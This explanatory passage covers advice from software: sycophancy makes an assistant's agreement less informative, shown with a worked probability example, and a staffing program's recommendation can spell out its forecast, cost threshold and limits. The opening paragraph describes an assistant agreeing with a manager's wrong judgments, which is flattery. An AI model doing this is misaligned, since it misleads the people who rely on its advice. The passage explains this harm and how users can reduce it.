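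Sycophancy makes an assistant's agreement less informative. Suppose a manager's judgments about staffing are right 70% of the time, and she asks an assistant whether it agrees with her. If it agrees with 90% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones, its agreement should raise her confidence to 91%. If it still agrees with 90% of her right answers but also with 80% of her wrong ones, her confidence should rise only to 72%. She can reduce sycophancy by describing the facts and her aim without revealing which answer she prefers. If she writes an answer first, she should keep it to herself until she has read the advice.

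### The same recommendation written twice

The shop's program could give its advice as a bare instruction:

> Saturday: roster four people.

Or it could add what the manager needs to judge whether the advice is relevant:

> The recommended roster for Saturday is four people for the tills, plus anyone you need for other jobs, such as the goods lift. The forecast is 300 customers, with a 30% chance of more than 320, which is too many for four people. It is based on past Saturday sales, the weather and public holidays, but not street closures or local events. The recommendation aims for the lowest cost, so five people would be better if a short-staffed Saturday would cost you more than about £330. This method was tested in town-centre shops.

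The £330 is the fifth person's £100 wage divided by the 30% chance that this person will be needed. It lets the manager apply her own view of the payoffs without redoing the forecast. She can also see that the program gives no value to stable shifts, and raise this with the owner if she thinks it should.

The longer version takes about 20 seconds to read. If she spends 30 seconds reading and thinking about it, and her time costs £24 an hour, each reading costs 20p, or £10 over 50 Saturdays. If it reminds her once a year that the program has no information about a street closure, and she saves £200 by rostering two people instead of four, she saves 20 times what the reading costs.

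The longer message could do more harm by prompting bad overrides. If the words "local events" led her to add a fifth person on three Saturdays when the event brought in no extra customers, she would spend £300 on wages, which is more than she had gained. When she can't judge an event's effect, reporting the event and leaving the estimate to the program would be safer.

A warehouse manager who gets a recommendation every five minutes would spend a tenth of her working day on them if she gave each one 30 seconds, and she would probably soon stop reading them, as doctors do with drug alerts. But most of the message stays the same from one recommendation to the next, so the supplier could explain the target, the aim and the validated domain when she starts using the program and again whenever one of them changes. Each recommendation would then need only the forecast and, when something the program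 can't take into account might matter, a short warning.
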